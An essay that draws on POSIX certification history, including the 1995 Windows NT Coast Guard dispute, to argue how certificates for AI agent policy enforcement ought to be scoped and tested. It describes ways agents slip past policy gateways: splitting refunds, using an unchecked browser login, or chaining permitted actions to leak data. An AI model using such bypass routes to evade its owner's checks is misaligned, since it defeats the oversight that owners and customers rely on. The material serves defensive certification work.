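# Certifying that AI agents follow policy: lessons from conformance testing of POSIX, the web and network protocols

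## What conformance testing is and what an agent framework promises

Conformance testing checks a product against the requirements of a written specification. Governments and industry bodies have relied on it since the 1980s for operating systems, network protocols and web browsers, where many companies build to the same standard and buyers want to know which ones comply. Makers of software for AI agents now advertise that an agent built on their product will follow its owner's rules, and some of them publish test suites or sell certificates to back the claim. Similar certificates for operating systems sometimes misled buyers thirty years earlier.

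### Specification, suite and certificate

A product conforms when it meets every requirement of the specification that applies to it. According to *Conformance Testing*, an introduction by Gray, Goldfine and colleagues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), conformance testing differs from testing for speed or robustness because it is possible only if the specification states the criteria.

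A conformance test suite is a fixed set of tests derived from the specification. It pairs legal and illegal inputs with the results a conforming product should give. Test writers usually start from a list of assertions, each a single statement about the product that can be tested as true or false. For an operating system, one assertion might be that opening a missing file returns a particular error code.

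Certification is a statement by a body other than the maker that a product has met stated requirements. In most programmes, a laboratory runs the tests and the certifier judges the results. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory's staff can run the tests competently, but makes no statement about any product. Many standards have none of these arrangements and rely on makers to test their own products. Gray and colleagues note that a programme may certify only products without errors, or may certify any product that completed the tests and list the errors for buyers to consider.

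Conformance does not guarantee interoperability, the ability of two separately built products to work together, though buyers tend to assume that a certificate does. For example, a standard may offer a choice of file formats and accept a product that supports any one of them. Two products that support different formats then both conform, but neither can read the other's files. Conformance also does not show which product is better, since a slow, badly documented operating system can conform as fully as an excellent one.

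### The POSIX programme in outline

POSIX, the Portable Operating System Interface, is a family of standards from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. It defines how a program asks an operating system for services such as opening a file or starting another program, and is based largely on Unix. It is meant to let a programmer write to the interface once and recompile the same source code on any conforming system. Its requirements are concrete. For example, NIST's *Portable Operating System Interface (POSIX)* (1993), the edition for federal buyers, requires a system to let a program hold at least 20 files open at once.

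NIST's POSIX programme shows the usual chain from a standard to a buyer. NIST adopted the standard as a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS), binding on agencies that wanted to buy a POSIX-like system. The IEEE drew up the list of assertions, and NIST wrote a suite to test them. In the process NIST (1991) described, a vendor typically bought the suite, ran it in-house and, once satisfied, hired a laboratory accredited by another NIST programme. Seven laboratories qualified at the start, including one that was part of Hewlett-Packard, a computer maker. The laboratory ran the suite and sent the results to NIST, which evaluated them and issued a Certificate of Validation.

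NIST then listed the product in a public register, which agencies could order on paper for $17 and check before buying. In September 1991 the register included Apple's A/UX 2.0.1 on three named Macintosh models, with the name of the laboratory that had tested it. Each certificate covered only the tested configuration and one part of POSIX, and this narrow scope later mattered in a dispute over Windows NT.

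The IEEE published the first POSIX standard in 1988, and NIST adopted it as FIPS 151 that September. FIPS 151-1 followed on 28 March 1990, the testing programme opened on 1 May 1991, and FIPS 151-2 became binding on 15 October 1993. For network protocols, NIST issued FIPS 146 in 1988, a profile of the international Open Systems Interconnection protocols for federal buyers. Its second revision, *FIPS PUB 146-2* (1995), let the purchasing agencies and the groups that wrote the profiles decide how much testing to do. Web standards came last, with the founding of the World Wide Web Consortium in 1994. Its members and the browser makers publish their tests, and nobody needs a certificate to ship a browser.

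### How an agent framework applies a policy

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up an order, sending an e-mail or paying out money. An agent framework is the software that connects the model to its tools. A policy is a rule about what the agent may do, written in prose or in a machine-readable language.

A shop might have an agent that answers complaints and pays refunds under one policy: *no refund above $200 without human approval*. This is an ordinary case. In *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds up to $200*, a post on a Shopify developer forum, the developer of such an agent asked which safeguards would make merchants comfortable without manual approvals. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, OpenAI's guide for agent builders lists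 large refunds among the decisions that an agent should pass to a person.

Suppose a customer writes that a $350 coat arrived torn. The framework gives the model the message and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it takes. The model answers with a tool call that names the refund tool and gives the amount, 350. The call is only structured text, so no money has moved yet. In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools, the client program then sends the call to a server, which executes it. Microsoft pointed out in April 2026 that the protocol has no built-in step for checking whether the agent may make a given call with given arguments.

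An enforcement point is a place in the software where an action stops for a policy check before it runs. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the policy layer of its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, defines eight such points in an agent's loop, including one just before a tool call and one just after the result comes back. At each point, the host (the program that runs the agent) sends a snapshot of the situation to the policy engine, which returns one of five verdicts: allow, warn, deny, escalate to a person, or transform, which substitutes an altered version such as redacted text. OpenAI describes the same kind of escalation in its own framework, where the model can still decide that an action is needed, but the run pauses until somebody approves or rejects it.

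The engine only returns the verdict, and the host has to carry it out. The engine is deterministic, so the same rules and the same snapshot always give the same verdict. It also fails closed, which means it returns a deny verdict if it hits an error.

Putting the rule in the model's instructions would be simpler, but it would then sit in the same stream of text as the customer's message and anything an attacker has planted there, as Microsoft explained when it introduced the specification. In an internal trial of 45 adversarial and 15 legitimate prompts, with written instructions as the only safeguard, Microsoft measured a violation rate of 26.67 per cent.

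Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers a product that works the same way. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* uses nearly the same shop as its example. Its rule, written in a policy language called Cedar, permits a call to the refund tool when the amount is below 1000. The gateway refuses any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. The check runs outside the agent's code, and each decision goes to a log.

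Such logs vary in what they contain. Microsoft lists execution outcomes among the things its toolkit records, but its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* says the log shows what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, with no check that the action succeeded in the outside world. An entry that reads "allowed, executed" is therefore weak evidence that the shop's customer got the money.

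### Two promises

Makers of these products promise two different things, often in one sentence. The *enforcement promise* is that the enforcement point applies the rules it is given to every action that reaches it. The *behaviour promise* is that the agent as a whole, including its model, tools, passwords and settings, stays within the policy.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) conflates enforcement with behaviour. It describes the product as intercepting every tool call, which is enforcement, and thereby "ensuring agents stay within defined boundaries", which is a claim about behaviour. AWS's technical documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, gives a narrower guarantee that covers only actions that go through the gateway. The feature left preview on 3 March 2026, according to AWS News Feed (2025), an index of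 the company's announcements.

Microsoft's wording went further. The project's description, as Gitpedia's *Agent governance toolkit* reproduces it, calls denied actions "structurally impossible" and ends by contrasting asking an agent to behave with "making it incapable of misbehaving". The first claim is defensible, provided the host carries out every verdict. The second does not follow from it, because an agent can misbehave through actions that no rule denies. Cloud Wars, a trade publication, nevertheless repeated the stronger phrase to business readers.

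Microsoft's own list of limitations is the best argument against the slogan. Microsoft concedes that an agent allowed to read a database and post to the chat service Slack can publish the customer list with two permitted actions. The refund policy has the same weakness, because an agent that pays the $350 as two refunds of $175 passes the check twice. The policy engine keeps no memory between calls, so a rule can catch the split only if the host includes earlier refunds in the snapshot and the rule adds them up.

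The agent may also have a bypass path, a way to act without passing the enforcement point. If the shop's agent holds a password for the payment company and can contact it directly, the refund rule never runs. Configuration can also undo the check. According to Microsoft's documentation, the toolkit's policy evaluator allows everything when no policies are loaded, and the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed".

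Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* demonstrates how an agent can break a policy even when the check written to enforce it works correctly. A bank's support agent had to verify authorisation before it accessed the data of sensitive customers. The developers had built a deterministic gate for deposit accounts, and it was tested and correct. The loan, brokerage and client-record services were added later and never called it. On a set of 72 generated prompts, the agent broke the requirement in 8 per cent of cases. A sternly worded prompt reduced that to 6 per cent, and one general rule that applied to all the services reduced it to zero. The bank and its customers were synthetic, so the percentages do not show how common such gaps are. The example matters to certifiers because testing the deposit gate alone, however thoroughly, would not have revealed the gap.

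The same agent had a second weakness, which matters for the words "without human approval". Some test customers claimed an authority that nobody had verified, and no field in their requests distinguished them from honest customers. Microsoft therefore could not write an exact rule to catch them and used a model as a classifier instead. With the classifier, the agent gave in to no coercive requests in 120 new cases, but it still mishandled 27 per cent of legitimate ones, the same rate as before. The shop can use an exact rule if approval reaches the enforcement point as a record from its own approval system, but that rule can't check approval that arrives as a sentence in the chat ("your manager already agreed to this").

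Microsoft's compliance note for the toolkit requires users to validate their whole implementation themselves. In effect, the company vouches for enforcement and leaves behaviour to the customer. That division is reasonable, but a buyer who has read only the slogan will not know about it.

### What a passed test can show

One failure is enough to refute a claim of conformance. If the policy requires approval above $200 and the gateway lets through an unapproved $350 transaction, the product under test does not conform, whatever else it gets right. Testers compare actual results with expected ones, a method that Gray and colleagues call falsification testing. A real mismatch shows non-conformance, but the absence of mismatches does not show how the product would handle inputs that nobody tried. A larger and more varied set of inputs justifies more confidence, though Gray and colleagues add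 that proof is generally impossible when a specification of any complexity is written in natural language.

The gap is easy to measure in the AWS tutorial, which ends with two tests, a $500 refund that the gateway should allow and a $2,000 refund that it should refuse. If somebody had typed 1900 instead of 1000 into the rule, both tests would still pass, as they would with any limit above $500 and up to $2,000. Adding requests for $999.99 and $1,000 would show whether the limit is $1,000.

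A sample rule in Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* permits refunds of less than 200. If a shop whose policy forbids refunds above $200 copied that rule, it would refuse a refund of exactly $200, and testers would notice only if they tried that amount. The refusal is a fault if the shop also meant its policy to permit every refund up to and including $200, but not if it meant only to ban larger ones.

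This rule is short enough that we can read it and prove how it behaves for every amount, which is better than testing a sample. The proof doesn't show whether the gateway checks every call against the rule or whether money can leave by another route.

The POSIX programme had the same gap. NIST (1995), the policy for certificates under FIPS 151-2, lists UNTESTED as an acceptable result for certain assertions for which nobody had written a test, so a system could earn its certificate without being checked against them. The policy also defines conformance as satisfying the standard "as tested by" the official suite. This definition was practical because it gave vendors and laboratories a fixed target, but it replaced the property buyers care about with the part of it that the suite could measure.

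An agent certificate can make that substitution on a larger scale. In the AWS tutorial, the reader sends both refund requests straight to the gateway from the command line, so no language model takes part. The two passes are therefore evidence only for the enforcement promise, and they would be the same whichever model the shop later connected.

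## Stating exactly what the certificate covers

In 1995 three companies disputed a contract to supply the US Coast Guard with up to 25,000 computers, and the outcome depended on what a POSIX certificate covered. The case went to the General Services Administration Board of Contract Appeals (GSBCA), a tribunal for disputes over federal computer purchases. *C3, Inc., and Tisoft, Inc. v. General Services Administration* (1995) is unusually useful to certifiers because NIST staff had to testify about what their certificates meant.

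### The tender and the winning bid

The Coast Guard's old workstations ran an operating system that needed hardware sold by only one company. The Coast Guard wanted to move towards open standards, so its tender required a POSIX-compliant operating system on every server, desktop and portable computer, with a separate NIST certificate for each pairing of operating system and hardware. The only applications that also had to "run under the POSIX operating system" were the database and the e-mail program, both of which the Coast Guard considered crucial to search and rescue and to law enforcement.

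Unisys won with Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5, which could run programs written for several operating systems. NT had a common core that controlled the hardware and a set of subsystems, each providing the interface for one family of programs. POSIX programs used the POSIX subsystem, and ordinary Windows programs used Win32. The Informix database that Unisys offered and the e-mail program, Microsoft Exchange Client, both used Win32.

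Unisys submitted seven certificates. Each named the tested product as "Microsoft Windows NT POSIX Subsystem, Version 3.5" and listed Windows NT separately as the system that hosted the tests. The losing bidders, C3 and Tisoft, argued that the certified POSIX operating system was only a part of NT, and that the two applications ran outside that part. A professor of computer science testified for C3 that the POSIX subsystem, the core and a piece of Win32 that handled input and output made up an operating system by themselves. The tender also supported the bidders' case, because it applied the "run under" condition to only two applications. The Coast Guard had no obvious reason to limit the condition to those two if any program on an NT machine would meet it.

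A database gains no portability from a POSIX interface that it never calls. Tisoft warned that the Coast Guard's programs would be portable only within an environment that Microsoft controlled.

### What NIST had tested

NIST's testing policy distinguished several ways of building a POSIX interface. A *native implementation* connects directly to the kernel, the core of the operating system, while a *hosted implementation* passes requests to the kernel services of some other kind of system. NIST's register listed NT under a variant, "cooperating-hosted", in which one operating system does the hosting and "another operating system" provides the conforming interface. A second expert for C3, who had helped develop the POSIX standard, argued from this wording that the other operating system was the POSIX subsystem with the kernel, so NT as a whole had no certificate. The certificates did not show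 the type of implementation, so buyers had to look it up in the register.

NIST's witnesses said more plainly that they had tested the interface, that it conformed, and that they could vouch for nothing else. One specialist said that NIST did not have a test suite for an operating system. The administrator of the testing programme said that NIST had deliberately not defined the term and "would not touch it with a 10-foot pole".

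The product name on the certificate was also weak evidence of which operating system had been tested. The laboratory wrote the name on the application form, and NIST copied it unchanged. NIST's policy stated that this name represented the operating system tested, but the specialist testified that in practice this was true only of native implementations, and NT's implementation was not native.

The Board itself had wrongly found as fact, in a 1994 case, that a NIST certificate covered an operating system, and it now corrected the error. If a tribunal that specialised in computer contracts could read a certificate too broadly, an ordinary purchasing officer could easily do the same.

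### Why the Board sided with Unisys

The GSBCA denied both protests on 9 June 1995. It held that NT was one operating system, as Microsoft's literature and most of the witnesses described it. It called the attempt to find a separate POSIX system inside NT "hypertechnical in the extreme". Buyers could not purchase the subsystems separately. Because the POSIX interface was an integral part of NT and the laboratory had run the tests on NT, the Board considered NT a POSIX-compliant operating system for the purposes of this tender. The two applications ran on NT, so they ran under a POSIX-compliant system, and the tender did not require them to use its POSIX interface.

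The history of the phrase supports this reading. The Coast Guard had added "run under the POSIX operating system" by amendment because it wanted to avoid emulation, in which a program runs through an imitation of a different operating system and may slow down. Its representative, who had never written a tender specification before, admitted that the text did not rule out emulation, and technical experts testified that the phrase had nothing to do with it. The protesters were therefore asking the Board to enforce a requirement that the Coast Guard had never intended.

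The Coast Guard had also deliberately left room for systems other than UNIX, to attract more bidders. It had considered requiring a native POSIX implementation but rejected the idea because only UNIX could have met the requirement. Microsoft deserves little blame on this point, because the certificates named the subsystem, the register gave the type of implementation, and NT's interface had passed. The Board was right about the contract. But the Coast Guard had paid for certified software, and the certificates gave it no assurance about the two programs that mattered most to it.

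The government's checks show how this happened. One official matched the certificates to the hardware and telephoned NIST to confirm them. Another confirmed that the database ran on Windows NT and left the question of POSIX to his colleagues. The official responsible for e-mail looked in the proposal for a statement that the program ran under POSIX and was satisfied when Unisys supplied one. Although each official did the assigned work, nobody was responsible for finding out which interface the programs used.

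Martha Gray, who ran NIST's POSIX testing programme, warned buyers after the ruling that they "need to be very specific" when they ask for POSIX. According to Route Fifty's *NT is Posix-compliant, GSBCA decides; ruling raises questions*, she pointed out that NT lacked optional features such as modem controls and mountable file systems, and she worried that many procurement managers did not understand the implications. NIST's policy accepted UNSUPPORTED as the result for an optional feature that a product lacked, so a system without the feature could earn the same certificate as one with it. Vendors had to document the optional features they did provide, but in a separate conformance document that a buyer had to know about and read.

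### Every channel, not only the tested one

An agent framework can repeat the Windows NT pattern if a laboratory tests only the enforcement point and the deployed agent can bypass it, for example through a shell, a browser or a second tool server. The agent's case is harder in one respect, because an agent with several channels may choose a different one on each run. Anyone who read the technical literature in 1995 could establish that the database used Win32, and that would not change from run to run.

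Makers publish such gaps, but a buyer has to look for them. According to the documentation for OpenAI's agent framework, tool guardrails (checks that run before and after a tool call) cover the functions that a developer defines as tools. They don't cover the tools that OpenAI hosts or the built-in ones that control a computer, run shell commands and apply patches to files. OpenAI also states that when several agents work in a chain, input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer.

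Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a sandbox that is off by default and confines shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it and follow permission rules instead, as Anthropic's documentation explains under "What runs outside the sandbox". A University of Vermont guide also tells users that Claude Code has two paths to their files. An owner who wants to keep the agent out of a payroll folder therefore has to block both paths, and a certifier has to check that both are blocked.

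Security engineers call the missing property *complete mediation*, which means the system checks every action against the policy before it takes effect, whatever route the action takes. It is one of the conditions for a reference monitor, the classic design for a component that enforces access rules. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of the US government's control text, requires such a monitor to be tamperproof, "always invoked" and small enough to analyse and test. "Always" includes start-up, recovery and maintenance. Microsoft's toolkit would fail that condition whenever no policies were loaded, because its evaluator then allows everything.

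Policy tests cannot establish complete mediation because each test begins by sending a request to the enforcement point. To establish it, the certifier needs a list of every channel through which the agent can cause an effect, and must test each one.

*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) shows how much listing the covered paths can change a claim. Son built an experimental operating system with a policy gateway in its kernel, and the first version of the paper claimed that the gateway mediated 100 per cent of 123 paths. A July 2026 revision withdrew that figure and reported a new count of 59 paths. The gateway checked 43 of them. Ten more needed no check, in Son's judgement, because they touched no governed resource, and the remaining six reached real resources unchecked. The new result is less impressive but more useful, because a buyer can find out whether an agent will use any of those six paths.

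Son, who compiled that list, also makes the product. A certifier also needs a record that the product under test did not write, because a gateway cannot log an action that never passes through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) takes that record from the operating system's kernel. It lists 15 paths that an agent's action can take, including tool calls, direct network connections, background processes and work delegated to other agents. Its software then replays a fixed set of actions, without a language model, and compares the control's log with the kernel's. An action counts as *checked* if it crossed an enforcement point, *prevented* if something outside the policy, such as a network block, stopped it, and *bypassed* if it took effect without crossing an enforcement point.

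In one configuration, Toyoda and colleagues combined the gateway from version 3.7.0 of Microsoft's toolkit with the permission system of Pi, an agent program. This combination checked all seven tool calls in the set of 15 actions. The other eight actions, including file writes and direct network connections, took effect without any policy check in every run. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. Together, the two arrangements covered 14 of the 15 actions.

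A certifier should state the experiment's limits in any report based on it. The 15 actions exercised only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the other 11 come from analysis of the designs. An action counted as "checked" if it crossed an enforcement point, even if the enforcement point made the wrong decision.

An enforcement point closer to the hardware is less likely to miss a tool, but it can check less about each request. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) explains that makers want to move it there because developers who attach a check to each tool by hand may forget one, whereas a block in the operating system doesn't depend on their diligence. *Kairos* (2026) likewise puts its monitor where data enters and leaves the host computer. But Toyoda and colleagues note that a kernel control has access to file names and network addresses, not the content of a request. It can detect that the agent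 contacted the payment company, but not whether the refund was $20 or $2,000. For a rule about amounts, it makes sense to combine a gateway that reads the amount with a network block that closes the other routes. In the guardscope runs, a block of this kind stopped both direct network connections.

### Three ways to pay a refund

For the shop whose policy forbids refunds above $200 without human approval, a certifier should first ask the payment company for a list of the keys and logins that can issue refunds from the shop's account. The certifier should then list what the agent can reach: its tools, every tool server, the shell, the browser, the network, any agents it can delegate to and any jobs it can schedule. Making both lists guards against an omission in either one.

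Suppose the search turns up three routes by which the agent can pay a customer:

- a refund tool on the shop's main tool server, which the gateway governs;
- a bank-transfer tool on a second server, for customers whose cards have expired, which the gateway also governs;
- the agent's browser, which it uses to look up orders and which is still logged in to the payment company's website with permission to issue refunds.

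The certifier uses a test account, so no real money moves. The gateway must first refuse one request that the policy forbids and log the refusal. Toyoda and colleagues begin their runs this way because a gateway that has started but isn't yet enforcing the policy would make every route look like a bypass. The certifier then requests a $150 refund and an unapproved $350 refund through each route and compares the gateway's log with the payment company's record.

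| Route | Amount | Gateway's log | Payment company's record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | $150 | Allow | Paid | Checked |
| Refund tool | $350 | Deny | No payment | Checked |
| Bank-transfer tool | $150 | Allow | Paid | Checked |
| Bank-transfer tool | $350 | Deny | No payment | Checked |
| Browser | $150 | No entry | Paid | Bypassed |
| Browser | $350 | No entry | Paid | Bypassed |

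The $150 refund through the browser complies with the policy, but it exposes the gap as clearly as the $350 one. Certifiers can therefore use harmless, permitted actions to look for bypass paths. A test suite that sent ten thousand refund requests only to the gateway would have missed the gap.

The payment company's record matters more here than the kernel's. A kernel sensor records activity only on its own machine, so when a tool on someone else's server moves money, the sensor may record only a network connection. For other policies, the independent record might be the mail server's list of sent messages or the database's log of changes.

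*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) sensibly requires the owner to deny or separately govern whatever the policy's map of tools leaves out. The shop's easiest remedy is to give the browser a login that can view orders but can't issue refunds. When the certifier repeats the test, the browser's result changes from bypassed to prevented. Governing the browser would take more work, because a click on a web page doesn't reach the gateway as a refund with an amount attached.

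The shop might prefer to leave the login unchanged and have the certifier list the browser as an exclusion. That is honest only if the certificate's main claim also excludes the browser. The certifier can still state that the gateway enforces the limit on two named tools, but a certificate headed "no refund above $200 without human approval" would be false, even if the small print disclosed the browser exclusion.

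### Writing the scope statement

A certificate's scope statement identifies what the laboratory tested and what it left out. The register of network products in the Coast Guard case contained a good early example. Microsoft had submitted the component of its Exchange mail system that passes messages between servers, without the program that people use to read and write them. NIST allowed the entry, but the responsible official had a note added that the component was unlikely to operate without a conforming partner, and that its relaying functions were "not claimed and not tested". The Board understood him to be concerned that readers might take the whole of Exchange for a conforming product. Exclusions need to be worded as carefully as claims, and this note was slightly inaccurate, because Exchange did exchange mail successfully in a live demonstration with its non-conforming user program.

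*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) uses a table that lists each claim, its evidence and what the author does not claim. This layout suits agents well. The paper also separates controls that act before an agent's action from records that somebody audits afterwards. Buyers need that distinction because an audit may find a wrong refund but will not stop it.

For the shop, with the browser login still in place, the statement could read as follows. The version numbers are invented.

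| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | The gateway refuses every refund request above $200 that has no approval record, on the governed channels listed here. |
| Product under test | Gateway 4.2.1; refund policy, revision 17; agent program 2.8. |
| Configuration | Policy loaded before the agent starts; gateway denies on error; approvals come only from the shop's approval system; network rules, revision 6. |
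| Tests | Refund suite 1.3, run on 1 December 2026; gateway log compared with the payment company's record. |
| Governed channels | Refund tool on the main server; bank-transfer tool on the second server. The check takes place before payment. |
| Blocked channels | Shell commands and direct network connections to the payment company. The laboratory tried both and neither got through. |
| Exclusions | The agent's browser can issue refunds of any amount without a check. The gateway does not add up several refunds on one order. |
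| Not claimed | That the agent as a whole complies with the shop's refund policy. |

The statement should include the version of the test suite, because a later version may contain tests that were never run on the product. NIST asked for the suite version in any claim of POSIX conformance. The statement should also give revision numbers for the policy and the network rules, because a change to either can open a channel even if the gateway's software stays the same. Even a careful list of channels may be incomplete, but naming each channel lets the owner notice when a new tool server is missing from the list.

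All of this should be on the certificate itself. NT's buyers had to consult a register for the type of implementation and a conformance document for the optional features. A short label, such as one of the conformance levels Microsoft has defined for agents, can't replace this detail.

Buyers can state exactly what they need when they invite bids. If the Coast Guard had written that the database must not run through emulation, bidders would have known what it wanted. A company buying a refund agent could require that *every refund the agent can cause, by any route, passes the enforcement point before payment*, and ask bidders to list the routes.

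## Turning a written policy into tests

A scope statement identifies the product a laboratory tested, but a buyer also needs to know what the tests covered. To test a product against a prose policy, someone first has to rewrite the policy as a list of statements that a test can show to be true or false. The POSIX committees wrote such a list for an entire operating-system interface, and a certifier can apply their method to the refund policy.

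### How POSIX became a list of assertions

IEEE 1003.3 (1991) set out the general method. IEEE 2003.1 (1992) applied it to the POSIX interface clause by clause, in the same order as the POSIX text.

In ISO/IEC's *Test methods for measuring conformance to POSIX* (2000), the international edition of IEEE 2003.1, assertion D02(A) states that the product's conformance document gives the name, number and date of the POSIX standard that applies. The A means every system must meet this assertion. D03(C) concerns a list of other international standards that the system makes available to programs. The C marks it as conditional, so it applies only if the system offers such standards and the maker documents this.

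The committees also separated base assertions, which need a test, from extended assertions, which may go without one. An assertion is usually extended because a test that works on every system would be too difficult to write.

Each assertion must produce a result code, even if nobody ran a test for it, so that a reader can count the assertions the laboratory did not test. The free-software project GNU warns programmers, in the manual for its testing tool DejaGnu, about commands that end a test early, because the assertion could then be missing from the output.

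Later drafts made the assertions more exact. IEEE's *Test Methods Specifications for Measuring Conformance to POSIX* (1998), a draft for the real-time part of POSIX, wrote them almost like small programs. IF gives the condition under which the assertion applies, SETUP gives the preparations, and TEST gives the behaviour to check. If the condition does not hold, the result is NO_OPTION. A final line lists the results that count as conforming, so the criteria for passing are set before anyone runs the test.

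### What NIST accepted as a result

NIST used eleven codes for its POSIX certificates, seven acceptable and four unacceptable.

| Code | Meaning | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| PASS | The test of a base assertion succeeded. | Yes |
| PASS_EXTENDED | The test of an extended assertion succeeded. | Yes |
| UNTESTED | Nobody has written a test for this extended assertion. | Yes |
| UNSUPPORTED | The system lacks an optional feature. | Yes |
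| NOT_TESTABLE | The system lacks something the test needs, such as terminal devices. | Yes |
| NOT_APPLICABLE | The assertion assumes a choice that the federal standard rules out. | Yes |
| UNUSED | An official interpretation has made the assertion invalid. | Yes |
| FAIL | The test of a base assertion failed. | No |
| FAIL_EXTENDED | The test of an extended assertion failed. | No |
| UNRESOLVED | The test could not finish. | No |
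| NOT_INITIATED | An earlier failure caused the suite to skip the test. | No |

Only the first two codes mean that somebody checked the assertion and found it true. The other acceptable codes have sensible uses, since a system without terminal devices can't take a terminal test. Oddly, though, UNTESTED, which meant that nobody had written a test, did not block the certificate, while NOT_INITIATED, which meant that a test existed but did not run, blocked it unless the laboratory could show that the fault lay in the test or the standard.

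This rule rewards leaving tests unwritten. If somebody writes a test for an extended assertion, the result changes from UNTESTED, which is safe, to either PASS_EXTENDED or FAIL_EXTENDED. The vendor gains nothing from a pass and can lose the certificate because of a failure. This did little harm in the POSIX programme, because NIST supplied the suite and required laboratories to run it unedited. The incentive matters more for agent frameworks, whose makers often write the suites themselves.

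Buyers could not easily find the gaps either. For each certificate, NIST offered a list of the assertions that had originally produced one of the four unacceptable codes. The list left out untested assertions because UNTESTED was an acceptable code. To count them, a buyer needed the testing guide that came with the suite, which gave the acceptable code for every assertion.

The list of assertions can itself be wrong, because people have to translate the standard to write it. In August 1994 NIST stopped requiring an audit of vendors' conformance documents because the IEEE had found that the assertions about documentation conflicted with the POSIX standard.

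### The traceability file

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol now require something similar for changes to their specification. Each team that builds a software library for the protocol has to interpret the specification's English, and tests written later sometimes showed that two supposedly compliant libraries disagreed. A library could also score 100 per cent on an outdated suite while missing major features.

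Under their rule, SEP-2484 (Specification Enhancement Proposal 2484), a change to the protocol's visible behaviour can become final only after somebody adds a test scenario to the common suite and the scenario passes on a reference implementation. A traceability file must accompany the scenario, with one row for every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the change. Each row names the check for that requirement or gives a reason for excluding it. A failed check on a SHOULD produces only a warning, and a MAY needs no row. Carleton (2026), a core maintainer of the protocol, says the revision of 28 July 2026 was the first to require these tests.

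If a row excludes a behaviour that other programs could detect but the test software can't yet check, the row should link to an open issue so that the missing test stays on somebody's list of work. If other programs can't detect the behaviour, the row only needs to state a reason for the exclusion.

This is a clear improvement on UNTESTED because a reader can see why a test is missing, but it sets no minimum for how many requirements must be tested. SEP-2484 discusses a change with ten MUSTs and eight exclusions, where either the requirements are hard to test or the author stopped early. The sponsor of the change is supposed to push back if the author stopped early, but the file would count as complete in either case. The sponsor also decides which sentences are requirements and does not review the test code. Changes that became final before the rule took effect need no file.

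The most important limit for safety is that the checks can use only behaviour another program could detect: messages, web status codes, login redirects, or the output and exit code of a local program. A requirement that a client show the user the full details of a payment before sending it, for example, would become an exclusion, because the messages would be the same whether or not anything appeared on the screen. The rule also exempts advice on hardening an implementation against attack, and it requires no security tests beyond those that a change's own MUSTs call for.

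The restriction makes sense for a communication protocol, because two programs need to agree only on what passes between them. But an agent's policy concerns what happens in the world, and a library could pass every protocol check and still forward the unapproved $350 refund. A certifier who adopts the traceability file should therefore define "visible" broadly enough to include independent records of an action's effects, such as the payment company's.

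### Generating tests from the policy text

Writing assertions by hand is slow, and several projects in 2026 used language models to write them. There is some evidence that an explicit list of rules helps. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), a study of ordinary software, a model wrote down what the code was supposed to do and then wrote tests. The tests found the bug in 54.9 per cent of 275 runs when the written specification included the rule that the bug broke, and in 19.4 per cent of 175 runs when it did not. Some of that difference may come from the bugs themselves, since a rule that is easy to write down may also be easy to test.

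Microsoft (2026) announced ASSERT, its tool for agents, on 2 June together with the Agent Control Specification. ASSERT turns a prose description into an editable list of permitted and forbidden behaviours, generates test conversations from the list, runs them against the agent and records the agent's tool calls. A language model then judges each run and cites the behaviour and the action on which it based its verdict.

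Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* describes two internal validation studies. The first tested three models on five behaviours, including flattery and tool misuse. ASSERT's tests covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as those of a comparable in-house method, and found about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. These gains are useful, but the ratios do not show what share of a policy either method covers.

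In the second study, the model judges agreed with human reviewers in about 80 to 90 per cent of cases, while the human reviewers agreed with one another in about 90 per cent. That is good enough for finding problems during development but weak for a certificate. At 90 per cent agreement, a person would dispute about 100 verdicts in 1,000, so an agent that had broken the policy 20 times could be hard to tell from one that never had. Where the rule is exact, as with a $200 limit, the certifier should compare amounts with the payment record instead of using a model judge. Microsoft itself warns against treating such an evaluation as a compliance certification.

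*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate. Tuan and Sanyal generated tests from an ontology, which is a structured description of an industry's concepts and rules. They compared this with three simpler ways of prompting a model, which gave it only the agent's role and industry, a set of invented customer types, or loose extracts from the same ontology. Each method produced three suites of 30 scenarios for each of five combinations of industry and country, so the four methods produced 1,800 scenarios in all. Tuan and Sanyal measured the suites against a checklist of 125 legal requirements, 25 for each combination.

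The ontology suites covered 48.3 per cent of the checklist on average and the customer-type suites 33.1 per cent. The other two methods covered about 41 and 45 per cent, and the ontology suites' lead over them was not statistically significant. A suite with more scenarios than there were requirements still missed about half of the requirements.

Tuan and Sanyal also planted 25 faults in the agents' instructions. The suites exposed between 40 and 57 per cent of them, depending on the method. The ontology suites exposed the fewest, although the differences between methods were not significant. Suites that covered more requirements did not catch more faults, so a certifier needs to measure both coverage and fault detection.

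The study has little independence. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote and judged the scenarios in the main experiment. Two other models later wrote scenarios too, but Claude Sonnet 4 still judged them. One author designed both the ontology and the checklist, and Tuan founded the company that develops the platform. To their credit, the authors disclose all this and report the comparisons that went against them.

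### Misreading the policy

A generated test can be well made and still test the wrong rule. If one model reads "above $200" as "$200 or more" and writes both the rule and the test from that reading, the test will pass. More tests from the same model won't reveal the mistake.

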